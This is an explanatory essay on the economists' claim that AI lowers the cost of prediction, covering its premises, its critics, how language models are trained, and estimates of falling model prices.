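# Is AI a Drop in the Cost of Prediction? The Economic Argument and Its Critics

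## The 2018 argument that AI makes prediction cheap

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, argue that recent advances in artificial intelligence (AI) amount to a fall in the cost of prediction. By prediction they mean using available information to generate missing information. They first published the argument in 2016 and expanded it into a book, *Prediction Machines*, in 2018. They reason that, as with any input that becomes cheaper, people will use more prediction and find new uses for it, and the value of other inputs will change as a result.

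"Prediction" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes forecasts of future events, such as a bank's estimate of whether a customer will default on a loan, and also inferences about the present, such as a doctor's diagnosis of a disease from a patient's symptoms.

### Machine learning

The technology behind the argument is machine learning, in which programmers supply examples instead of rules. Suppose the bank has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and whether they repaid. A program starts with an adjustable formula that turns a borrower's details into a probability of default. It compares the formula's output with what happened and adjusts the numbers in the formula to reduce the errors, repeating this until the output closely matches the records. The result is called a fitted model. A close match proves little by itself, because a flexible enough formula can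 match almost any set of records, including patterns that arose by chance. The bank therefore leaves some borrowers out of the fitting and tests the model on them, which statisticians call an out-of-sample test. If the model passes, the bank can use it to estimate how likely new applicants are to default.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence*, explained the appeal of the method using the example of a basket of groceries. A programmer could try to describe an apple by its colour and shape, but other objects share both, and each refinement makes the description more complex. A program given millions of labelled pictures can instead use the correlations between the word "apple" and colour, shape, texture and context to identify an apple in a new picture.

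Earlier AI mostly ran on written rules. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) recount in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that the rule-based systems of the 1960s and 1970s became very good at chess and could guide robots in tightly controlled factories. By the 1980s researchers could see that these systems did not cope with messier settings, and much of the funding disappeared. The economists do not count rule-following systems as prediction technology, so their argument covers only the learning systems that came afterwards.

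### From a 2016 essay to a 2018 book

The idea grew out of the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme that Agrawal founded for young science-based companies. Gans told UX Magazine in February 2026 that so many of its start-ups had claimed to do artificial intelligence that he and his colleagues began to wonder what the founders meant. The founders talked of brains and neural networks, but to Gans and his colleagues the technology looked like an advance in statistics.

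Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) presented the idea in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, published on the *Harvard Business Review* website on 17 November 2016. They recalled that most economists had not shared the excitement over a "New Economy" in 1995 because the old economic tools still worked. Digital technology lowered the cost of search and communication, so people did more of both and more of whatever went with them. They proposed to treat machine intelligence the same way. The essay already contained the main consequences, including a rise in the value of human judgment, which drew most of the objections in the comments below it.

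In the 2017 article, in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, Agrawal and colleagues cautioned that prediction is not the same as automation. They divided a task into data, prediction, judgment and action, so a machine that only predicts takes over one part of it. The book came out on 17 April 2018, according to the Rotman School of Management. The 2016 essay had focused on judgment as what would gain value, but in an interview from around the time of the book, which became McKinsey Quarterly's *The economics of artificial intelligence*, Agrawal added data and action. The authors have kept the core claim since, and *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) applies it to programs that write and draw.

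### Arithmetic as the precedent

The argument rests mainly on a comparison with computers. In this account, all semiconductors did was make arithmetic cheap. "Computer" had once been a job title for people who did sums. When machines took over this work, the first customers were those who already had a lot of arithmetic to do, such as census offices and armed forces. Businesses then began to calculate more in accounting and in estimating demand.

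People next began using arithmetic for work that had never involved it. A film camera makes a picture through a chemical reaction, while a digital camera measures light at many points, stores the measurements as numbers and calculates the picture from them. Engineers could turn photography into an arithmetic problem once calculation was cheap enough, though few people in the 1960s would have called it one. The same happened in music and communications. Value within photography also shifted, as demand rose for the hardware and software in digital cameras and fell for the chemicals in film.

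The comparison is useful because it directs attention to uses of prediction that nobody would find by looking only at where people predict today, but it cannot show that AI belongs in the same class as the semiconductor. The authors' shorter accounts also leave out that how often a cheap prediction is wrong depends on whether new cases resemble the old ones, whereas a correct sum stays correct wherever it is used. For this reason, the authors usually refer to the "quality-adjusted" cost of prediction, which falls if the same money buys a more accurate prediction or if the same accuracy takes less money.

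### The four premises

Stripped of its examples, the argument rests on four premises.

1. Recent AI is prediction technology.
2. The cost of prediction is falling steeply.
3. When an input becomes cheaper, people use more of it, including in places where they did not use it before.
4. The complements of machine prediction (data, judgment and action) gain value, while human prediction, which is its substitute, loses value.

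Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb support premise 1 largely by pointing to the methods that make up machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they note that economists already know most of the concepts in the standard textbooks, such as regression, from statistics, and that the newer techniques also estimate an unknown from what is known. They describe machine learning as an advance in one aspect of intelligence, not in general intelligence. Premise 1 is only about machines and does not depend on whether human thought is itself a kind of prediction. They take no position on that question, and note that many neuroscientists and psychologists reject the idea.

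Premise 2 can be tested by measurement. The authors attribute the fall in the cost of prediction to faster computers, better sensors, more and cheaper data storage, and improved algorithms. An extract from the book in Outlook Business gives the example of Google Translate, which could provide better translations than before for the same computing cost.

Premise 3 starts from the downward-sloping demand curve, the textbook rule that people buy more of a thing when its price drops. By this rule, a bank that already predicts fraud will do so more often as prediction gets cheaper. The rule does not guarantee new uses, because someone must also see that a problem can be recast as one of prediction. The argument's standard example is driving. Engineers had tried to write a rule for every situation a car might meet, but there was no end to the situations on a city street. The alternative was to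 record human drivers along with the data from a car's sensors, and have a machine predict what a human driver would do.

Premise 4 is based on complements and substitutes, and the authors explain complements with golf. Clubs and balls are complements because a golfer needs both. If clubs become cheaper, more people buy them, and demand for balls rises. Rented clubs are a substitute for bought ones, so demand for rentals falls. Economists measure this relation by the cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in demand for one good divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes.

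Machine prediction corresponds to the cheaper clubs. Data is a complement because a model needs examples. Action is a complement because a prediction is worth nothing unless it changes what someone does. Agrawal told McKinsey Quarterly about a start-up that could forecast demand for yogurt very well, but its forecasts were worth nothing until a grocer used them to decide how much yogurt to buy. The authors use "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. A scan may give the odds that a tumour is malignant, but someone still has to weigh a needless operation against a missed cancer.

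Human prediction loses value as machine prediction gets cheaper. London taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets to predict the fastest route, and navigation apps now offer much the same service to anyone with a phone. Agrawal and colleagues observe that the drivers remained as skilled as before but lost their advantage over everyone else.

Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to challenge, and readers challenged it in the comments on the 2016 essay. One asked why judgment should be a complement to prediction at all, since a machine that can predict what a driver would do might also predict what most people would decide about an ethical question and adopt that answer. Another reader identified the problem: someone still has to judge what to do about a prediction of the state of the world, but a prediction of what a person would do replaces that person's judgment. The driving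 example, the authors' favourite illustration of premise 3, predicts what a person would do, so it is hard to reconcile with premise 4.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had already partly conceded the point in the essay, where they wrote that some judgment tasks would become series of predictions. A year later they called the judgment part of a task "a moving target". Agrawal was blunter when the book came out, saying that AI "doesn't do judgment". The later formal model maintains the distinction between prediction and judgment by assuming that only humans can exercise judgment.

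Another objection in the comments was that more demand for a complement raises its price only if supply does not grow just as fast. If factories can make more golf balls at the same unit cost, golfers buy more balls and the price hardly moves. The reader argued that programmers and bankers who lose their jobs to machines will likewise look for work that calls for empathy, and that the larger pool of applicants will push down pay in that work. The four premises do not rule this out. The authors became more guarded about employment over time. In 2016 they wrote that the falling value of human prediction "does not spell doom for human jobs", but by 2019 they had concluded that they could not assess the net effect on labour, even in the short run.

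### Purpose, interests and critics

Gans said in the 2026 interview that he and his co-authors wanted to make artificial intelligence "completely boring" by treating it as computational statistics. He described the term as exciting, with a long history in science fiction. Businesses were trying to decide how much attention to give AI, and he thought the name raised expectations that the statistics could not meet.

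That expectation has proved less accurate than the classification. Gans now says that language models, which produce text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), handle language far better than anyone had expected. Agrawal similarly admitted in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024) that the three had imagined such uses in 2018 but had not expected them to arrive so quickly. Both men still call the technology prediction. If they are right, the label describes how a system works and sets no obvious limit on what it can do, so a manager who expected little from "just prediction" would have been badly misled.

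The other aim was to give executives practical advice. Agrawal advised them to break their company's work into tasks, pick out those that relied heavily on prediction, and rank them by the estimated return on building a machine for each. To find larger changes, he suggested imagining a machine's accuracy as a volume knob and continuing to turn it up. The authors estimated that they bought about one in twenty of the items Amazon recommended to them. At some higher rate, Amazon might do better to send goods before people ordered them and collect the ones they did not want. Gans said in 2026 that Amazon could probably already predict demand for some products well enough. He thought the hard part would be rebuilding its logistics, and that customers might not want the service anyway.

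Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also have a commercial stake in the subject. In disclosures attached to a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, all three list paid talks and consulting, and Agrawal and Gans report royalties from their books on AI. Gans is paid by the Creative Destruction Lab, has equity in start-ups and co-founded All Day TA, which sells an AI teaching assistant. Goldfarb, who states that he has no direct conflicts of interest, runs a consulting company whose clients have included Microsoft and Meta, and has investments in several AI start-ups. Agrawal says on the *Disclosure* page of agrawal.ca that he co-founded Sanctuary AI and Intrepid Growth Partners, and he mentions economics research with Google.

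These interests are relevant to the evidence, but not to the logic of the argument, which anyone can check. Some of the evidence comes from the authors' own work with the Lab. They reported in 2019 that very few of the several hundred AI start-ups they had examined through the Lab were building products that plainly replaced labour. Founders looking for customers and investors may have had reasons to describe their products as helping workers.

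Critics make three objections to the argument. The first is that much of what companies sell as prediction is only fit to past data, meaning that the model matches outcomes its builders already knew. The second is that even a correct forecast is not enough to decide what to do, because choosing an action requires knowing what difference it would make. The third is that a model built on correlations, with no account of the process that produces them, can fail when the world changes.

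## What counts as prediction

Whether recent AI is prediction technology depends on how much the word "prediction" covers. In their 2019 chapter on prediction and judgment, Agrawal and colleagues define it, "most broadly", as "the ability to take known information to generate new information". This includes both forecasts and estimates of the present, which they call nowcasts.

The definition also covers classification and clustering. Classification puts each case into one of several known categories, as when a bank sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks. Clustering has no categories to begin with, as when a shop uses a program to group similar customers by their purchase records. The economists count this as prediction too, because the group each customer belongs to is new information. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, notes that people in the field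 do not usually call clustering prediction, and that it is hard to check a cluster beyond asking whether it makes sense. The bank can find out whether its program was right because a borrower eventually repays or defaults, but no later event shows whether a customer really belonged in a particular group.

### The machine-learning sense and the everyday sense

In machine learning, a model predicts well if its errors are small on new cases from the same source as the cases it learned from. Passing these out-of-sample tests is the only requirement, even if the model makes no sense to anyone. Malik writes that a model linking the positions of the planets to events in people's lives would be "perfectly valid to use" for machine-learning purposes if it kept passing such tests.

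Malik traces this to a difference in aims. A statistician and a machine-learning researcher may fit the same formula, such as one that multiplies a borrower's income and debts by certain weights and adds up the results. The statistician usually wants to know the weights, because they may reveal how debt and default are related, while the machine-learning researcher will accept any weights that make the output match what borrowers do. With limited data, the two aims can conflict. A formula that leaves out a real influence on default sometimes predicts better than the correct formula, because estimating each extra weight adds some error.

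Prediction in this sense requires only correlation, whichever way causation runs. A disease causes symptoms, and a program can work back from the symptoms to the disease. In Malik's example, murders and ice cream sales both rise in hot weather, so a program could use either one to predict the other. People easily forget this. In the late 1970s the statistician Leo Breiman analysed delays in criminal cases and showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree, a chart of questions asked in sequence that ends in an estimate. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer. On the way out Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N "were dragging their feet". Malik points out that the tree's estimates would have been just as good if the district had stood in for something else, such as a shortage of resources.

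Physicists often mean more by "prediction." They use it for the outcome of an experiment, or for something nobody would have expected without the theory, such as the bending of light by gravity in general relativity. Malik thinks machine learning would look very different if its researchers had adopted that standard.

In ordinary speech a prediction is a forecast. *Prediction and explanation are not causation*, an essay for non-specialists, says most people would laugh at an offer to use data from 2020 to "predict" 2019, though the usage is legitimate in statistics. In *Limits to prediction*, notes for a course at Princeton, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) deny that recognising objects in pictures is a "true prediction" problem, because it involves no future event. But the extract from the economists' 2018 book in Outlook Business calls this task predicting the name of an object in an image.

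| Case | Economists' sense | Machine-learning sense | Everyday sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a face in a photograph | Yes | Yes, if accurate on new photographs | No |
| Flagging a fraudulent card payment | Yes | Yes, if accurate on new payments | No, the payment is already honest or fraudulent |
| Diagnosing a tumour from a scan | Yes | Yes, if accurate on new patients | No, unless the question is how the tumour will grow |
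| Tomorrow's rain | Yes | Yes, if accurate on new days | Yes |
| A rule-based chess program's move | No, according to the authors | No, it learned from no examples | No, though the program looks ahead |

A card payment is already either fraudulent or legitimate when the bank has to decide whether to accept it, so the bank is uncertain about a present fact. It may find out only weeks later, when a customer complains, which makes card fraud feel more like a forecast than the table suggests. The 2018 book lists it among areas "traditionally associated with forecasting". Diagnosis also concerns something that is already true, in this case of the patient's body. The economists' chapter quotes a report that a machine might give on a mass in a patient's liver: a 66.6 percent chance that it is benign, 33.3 percent that it is malignant and 0.1 percent that it is not real.

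Narayanan and Salganik give a reason to think these tasks differ in difficulty, which would make this more than a dispute about words. Tomorrow's weather develops from today's with some random disturbance, and the disturbances accumulate, so next week's weather is harder to predict than tomorrow's. A photograph of a cat also results from a process, in which genes shape an animal and a camera turns the animal into an image. A program that names the animal works backwards through this process, from the output to the input. Because noise tends to accumulate in the forward direction, backward problems tend to be easier.

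They offer this as a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions, such as working out the cause of a fire from the ashes, which is also a backward problem. Still, several of the economists' leading examples, including recognizing faces and reading medical images, are backward problems. The broad definition of prediction covers both interpreting images and forecasting, but machines' record with photographs gives a retailer little reason to expect equally accurate forecasts of next year's sales.

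### Whether arithmetic is prediction too

A useful definition also has to exclude some things. A calculator takes two known numbers and generates a third that its user didn't have, so arithmetic fits the economists' wording as well as naming a face does. So does a rule-based chess program, which generates a good move from a position and the rules. The economists exclude rule-based systems, and their comparison with computers requires arithmetic to be a different input from prediction, but their definition alone doesn't justify either exclusion.

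Defining "new" information as information that the known facts do not already contain would exclude sums from prediction, but it would also exclude fitted models. In the information theory of the mathematician Claude Shannon, a fixed calculation cannot add information to its inputs. This applies to a sum, and also to a bank's estimate for an applicant, which is calculated from past records and the applicant's details.

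Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that Shannon's theory gives such results because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They show that calculation can create information for an observer with limited power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games including chess. It started with the rules and a learning procedure, and used no human games. They write that to assert AlphaZero learned little or nothing this way "is clearly missing the mark". Their approach lets a fitted model count as a source of new information again, but it also lets a calculator count as one.

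Sums and estimates of default differ in how they go wrong. A sum follows from its numbers, so anyone who adds without a mistake gets the right answer, but an estimate of default can be wrong even if the computer makes no mistake, because the behaviour of past borrowers does not determine what the next one will do. If prediction means drawing conclusions from examples that do not guarantee them, then machine learning counts as prediction, while calculators and hand-written chess rules do not. AlphaZero also counts, since it learned from games against itself. Under this definition, Premise 1 is informative, because it would have been false of most AI in the 1970s. But it also becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that recent AI is machine learning, which few people would dispute.

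The economists use a narrower idea when they turn to mathematics. In their formal model a prediction is a signal about the state of the world. A bank starts from the general rate of fraud, receives a signal about one payment and revises the odds for that payment. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff:

$$\max_{x} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Here x is the action (approve or refuse), θ is the state of the world (honest or fraudulent), s is the signal, F(θ|s) gives the probability of each state after the signal, and u is the payoff from each action in each state. The theory assumes that the decision maker has already worked out everything that follows from the known facts, so a calculator has no role in this model.

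The authors therefore use the broad definition to classify AI, but the narrow one to work out how cheap prediction affects the value of judgment. They acknowledge that their model "emphasizes prediction about the state of the world". Its results apply to an AI system only if the system's output is information about the state of the world. A fraud detector clearly meets this condition. A program that writes a letter is harder to place, because it is not obvious what state of the world the letter is about.

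### How a language model predicts the next token

The programs that write letters are language models, and their training begins with literal prediction. For example, the training program might give the model "She put the kettle on to make" and hold back the last word, "tea". The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.60 to "tea", 0.25 to "coffee" and 0.02 to "soup", with the rest spread over thousands of others.

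The program then looks at the word that really came next and works out a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For "tea" at 0.60 the penalty is about 0.5. Had the model given "tea" only 0.02, the penalty would have been about 3.9. The program works back through the layers of the network and adjusts the numbers in them slightly, so that "tea" would have received a higher probability. It does the same at every position in the sentence, and across an enormous collection of text. For a text of n tokens, the training tries to make this average penalty small:

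$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls next-token prediction "the fundamental training objective" of modern language models. *RLP* (2025) traces the idea to a paper that Shannon published in 1951. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, such as what kettles are for, as well as which words tend to follow which.

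When the model writes, there is no hidden answer. It produces probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token according to them and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces a whole letter.

That is the basis for the economists' 2024 title, *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*. In May of that year, Agrawal told the Technology Policy Institute that ChatGPT is a "next-best-word predictor" and that seeing AI as prediction reminds people "there's no ghost in the machine". Gans, who takes the same view, argued in the 2026 interview with UX Magazine that someone who asks a language model for a letter must then decide whether it is good enough to send. On his account, the user is still asking for information that helps with a decision.

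This describes the models' training accurately, but it fits their use less well. Someone who asks for a letter wants one that will get their deposit back, not the words that would probably follow the request on the internet. In the case of loans, the builders can say exactly what counts as an error. Mullainathan (2023) wrote in *Generative AI and Society*, slides for a meeting of the US president's science advisers, that with generative AI "we do not even know what the task is". He called this a "sharp difference from supervised learning", in which programmers supply the right answers. A low average penalty on held-back text shows that a model predicts text well, but it does not measure how good its letters are.

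### Rewards in place of text

Developers now add a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from existing text. A program or a person scores each attempt, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, and the training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as prominent products of this two-stage training.

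That paper tested the recipe on parity, which is whether a string of 50 binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so rough resemblance to earlier strings doesn't help. Models that went through both stages did better than models that only learned to predict the next token, and their outputs grew longer during the second stage. The paper describes the task as "predicting" the parity, although the digits completely determine the answer. Machine-learning researchers, like the economists' definition, seem to count arithmetic as prediction.

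After the second stage of training, the model's probabilities reflect what has earned rewards and no longer estimate what people write. Suppose seven in ten web pages give the same wrong answer to a puzzle. A model that only matched text should give that answer a probability of about 0.7. Once developers reward correct answers, training pushes that probability towards zero.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict, however. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token, and found that it became better at predicting tokens. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* describes a similar scheme that rewards a model for predicting the next stretch of text. The reward can also be for something other than prediction, such as writing a computer program that runs. The economists' 2019 chapter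 includes reinforcement learning in a list of tools that "predict outcomes". That description is fair when the outcome is a token or a score, but it is less clear what a model predicts when its developers reward it for repairing a program that nobody has repaired before.

Commentators were already divided in 2024 over whether language models were "glorified autocomplete". Ball's *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) argued that reinforcement learning was proving that description wrong. Researchers still disagree. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) argues that the first stage of training produces a predictor that can simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, "the Assistant". When a user asks a question, the model works out how the Assistant would respond. It holds that this basic picture remains true after the later training. In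 2024, Anthropic had described that training as the part that turns Claude "from a predictive text model into an AI assistant", in a passage quoted in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*.

The two statements are compatible, since a model might be an assistant by predicting what one would say. But this kind of prediction is unusual because the Assistant doesn't exist apart from the training that shaped it, whereas a borrower repays or defaults regardless of what the bank's model estimates. If the developers reward a different way of answering, they change both the prediction and what is being predicted.

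Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the label for nearly the opposite reason. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models do not predict enough. Sutton argued that someone with a model of the world predicts what will happen and then sees what does happen, but a language model in conversation has no prediction of how the other person will reply. Patel objected that one can ask it for a prediction. Sutton answered that it would respond to the question, but nothing the person then said would surprise it. His objection applies better to a model in use than to one in training, where each prediction is checked against the next token of the text. Training on tasks also exposes the model to the consequences of its outputs, but it rewards success rather than accurate predictions of what would happen.

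Some of the dispute comes from treating a description of how a model is trained as a description of what happens inside it. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes this complaint, pointing out that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Its best evidence is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is itself a next-token task. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating them. This mechanism can't be inferred from the label "next-token predictor". The economists can accept all this because they define prediction by its inputs and outputs.

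### When the output is an action

Agents are harder to fit into the definition. An agent is a language model that developers have connected to other software, so that some of its tokens work as commands. When asked to fix a faulty program, it writes a command to open a file. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it stops or runs out of time. The model is still producing one token after another. But the economists treat prediction and action as separate parts of a task, and the two are hard to separate when the model's output can be a command that deletes a file.

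In an article for a course at the Rotman School of Management, Goldfarb said that a human decides "what action to take with those predictions". That is true of a doctor reading a scan, but not of an agent that works unattended, although people still choose its task and what to reward in training. The 2019 chapter did allow for machines that act without a human in the loop, such as self-driving cars. In that design, the machine makes identifiable predictions, such as where the other cars will go. But an agent that has learned from rewards produces a command because similar commands have led to success, and the command may not estimate any missing fact.

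The label is still useful for understanding the first stage of training and the weaknesses that come with it. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University calls language models "generative statistical models of human language" and considers it a "category error" to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. The paper explains that training for good average performance makes results better in common situations but worse in rare ones, and the model may give no sign that it has reached a rare one. A company that uses an agent for unusual work has reason to check it for this weakness.

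To judge how an agent will behave, though, the company also needs to know what the developers rewarded, which the word "prediction" leaves out. The word may also mislead about prices. When it becomes cheaper to estimate which part of a program is faulty, employing someone who can fix the fault becomes more worthwhile. But if AI can supply the fixed program cheaply, it is a substitute for that person's work, whereas premise 4 counted action as a complement to prediction.

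## How far costs have fallen and which problems became prediction problems

Premise 2 is that the cost of prediction is falling steeply, and premise 3 is that people respond by predicting more and in new places. To test premise 2, a bank needs the quality-adjusted price, which here means the cost of an answer at a fixed level of accuracy. Comparing this year's bill with last year's is not enough, because this year's predictions may be better. The quality-adjusted price can fall even while the best model on the market becomes more expensive.

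### What an answer costs

The full cost of an answer, C, includes more than the charge for running the model:

$$C = \frac{T}{N} + u + d + k + eL$$

T is the cost of training the model, and N is the number of answers that cost is spread over. Running the model once costs u, obtaining data about the new case costs d, and checking the answer costs k. The last term is e, the share of answers that are wrong, multiplied by L, the average loss from a wrong answer. A bank that spends $1 million training a fraud detector and uses it on 100 million payments spends one cent per payment on training, however little each run costs.

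*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) uses a similar breakdown in a theoretical model of when a firm should give a task to an AI system instead of an employee. The model spreads the cost of training over the number of uses, then adds the costs of operation and capability and penalties for unreliability, regulatory breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. In the model, an AI system that costs less to run can still be the more expensive choice once the firm counts these risks.

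According to the extract from the economists' book in Outlook Business, the leading methods caught about 80 percent of fraudulent card transactions in the late 1990s and between 98 and 99.9 percent by the time of the book. Going from 98 to 99.9 percent reduces the number missed from 200 to 10 in every 10,000 frauds. That lowers the quality-adjusted price of prediction even if the bank pays as much as before for each run. However, the catch rate doesn't account for false alarms, so a detector that refused every payment would have a catch rate of 100 percent.

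### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score with a language model on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold drop each year. Roodman and Bye put this at six times the pace for computing, the precedent on which the economists built their argument. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the computing data in the comparison end in 2001.

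Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI released a model that could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

The fall in this example is much steeper than the average of 13-fold a year, which compounds to less than 50-fold over 18 months. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only about fivefold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If that is right, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which helps buyers but can't continue once the premium is gone.

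The pace also varies by task. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. TechSpot notes that costs on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

| Part of the cost | In a bank's fraud check | Whether Epoch AI's figure includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Building the model | Only as far as the seller recovers it through the price |
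| Each use | Running the model on one payment | Yes |
| Data | Collecting details of the payment | No |
| Checking | Paying staff to review flagged payments | No |
| Errors | Missed frauds and refused honest payments | No, it holds the score fixed but puts no price on wrong answers |

The omissions matter because at a score of 75 percent, one answer in four is wrong. A wrong answer does no harm in a benchmark, but a company that acts on one may lose a great deal. One commenter on the article argued that finished work also requires retries, software to check the output and a person to approve it, and expected the price of these to fall far more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, asked how the estimate accounts for the losses of AI companies. If investors are subsidising the price, it has fallen faster than the cost of producing an answer.

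The estimate also has little bearing on the simpler models behind many of the economists' examples. A formula that estimates loan defaults was already almost free to run in 2018. Most of a bank's spending on it goes to data and the staff who build and check it. Cheaper language models reduce that spending only if they can do some of the staff's work.

### Why other estimates are lower

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and estimated how the price per token changed across the market for models of the same capability. The price fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (margin of error 10 to 59 percent), whereas a 13-fold fall in a year is a drop of 92 percent.

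Price cuts on existing models explain little of the decline Zhu found, because those prices fell by only about 7 percent a year. Most of the decline happened when companies released better models at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Half of the decline occurred in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's describes the whole range of models on sale. The price per token also differs from the price per answer, because some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply. A model that charges half as much per token as another but writes three times as many tokens costs 50 percent more per answer. Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but could not establish that it had fallen. The available token counts came from a single measurement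 in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options. Zhu concludes that these data cannot be used to test Epoch AI's figure.

Both estimates rely on benchmark scores, which can be too high if information about the answers reaches a model during training or testing, a problem called data leakage. Zhu examined nine of the benchmarks used to put models on a common capability scale, and six behaved differently for newer models in a way consistent with leakage. Removing those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but it reduced the estimated fall to about 29 percent a year, with a margin of error that includes no fall. If leakage has inflated the scores of newer, cheaper models, Epoch AI's estimate will also be too high.

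*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, but that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen. Both can be true because a buyer who always wants the newest model may pay for a larger one that reasons for longer. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for buyers who need a fixed standard of answer and can switch models, but buyers who keep raising their standard may never spend less.

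### When a prediction becomes worth buying

Suppose a payments company could run a check that saves $20 in one case out of 10,000. On average, the check is worth 0.2 cents a payment. If it costs 30 cents to run, the company would lose 29.8 cents each time, so it doesn't run it. If it costs 0.04 cents, the company gains 0.16 cents a payment, or $1,600 on a million payments.

Cheaper prediction makes it worthwhile to look for problems that were once too rare to bother with. If finding a problem saves $20, a 30-cent check has to find one at least once in 67 cases to cover its cost, while a 0.04-cent check has to find one only once in 50,000.

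False alarms can cancel the gain. Suppose the check also flags one honest payment in 1,000, and clearing each one takes $3 of an employee's time. This adds a cost of 0.3 cents a payment, which is more than the check is worth, so the company would lose money even if the model were free. Once the price of running a model is this low, a further 13-fold drop matters less than a modest reduction in false alarms.

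Evidence on how buyers have responded is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that cheaper tokens had not produced a surge of demand for the best models, and that the market was starting to price tokens like wheat or salt. It cited a Citadel Securities note about a split between the few technology-heavy firms that can afford frontier models and other firms, which use "everyday" AI. This is consistent with premise 3, because a firm that moves to a cheaper model may ask many more questions and still pay less. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That suggests rapidly growing use, but AI companies also need computing power to train new models, so customer use accounts for only part of the increase.

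### Driving and translation

To turn a task into a prediction problem, someone has to find a question whose answer can stand in for the task. For driving, the question is what a good human driver would do next. Agrawal explained to McKinsey Quarterly that this works because a driver meets endless situations but can respond in only a few ways, by turning left or right, braking or accelerating.

To train the program, a person drives a car equipped with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The program predicts each of the driver's actions and learns from its mistakes. When the predictions are good enough, the developers let the program control the car.

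A program trained only to imitate good drivers has few examples of how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because good drivers rarely do it. A small error can put the car in a position that is rare in its training data, where the program's next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers can add examples of recovery, often from simulations, and train models to predict what other road users will do.

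In 2026 driverless taxis carry paying passengers in parts of several American and Chinese cities. Treating driving as a prediction problem has produced a working service, but Gans doubts it will bring the benefits people expected. He told UX Magazine that passengers were supposed to work or sleep in self-driving cars, yet hardly anyone does either in an Uber, where someone else is already driving.

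Translation went through a similar change. Early programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. They needed a rule for deciding whether the English word "bank" meant a riverbank or a place that lends money, more rules for the exceptions, and similar rules for thousands of other words. Around 1990, researchers at IBM instead used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Their program estimated from the paired sentences which English words tended to correspond to which French ones, then used those estimates to find the most probable English version of a new French sentence. Later systems used neural networks, trained on human translations, that read a sentence in one language and predict its translation piece by piece.

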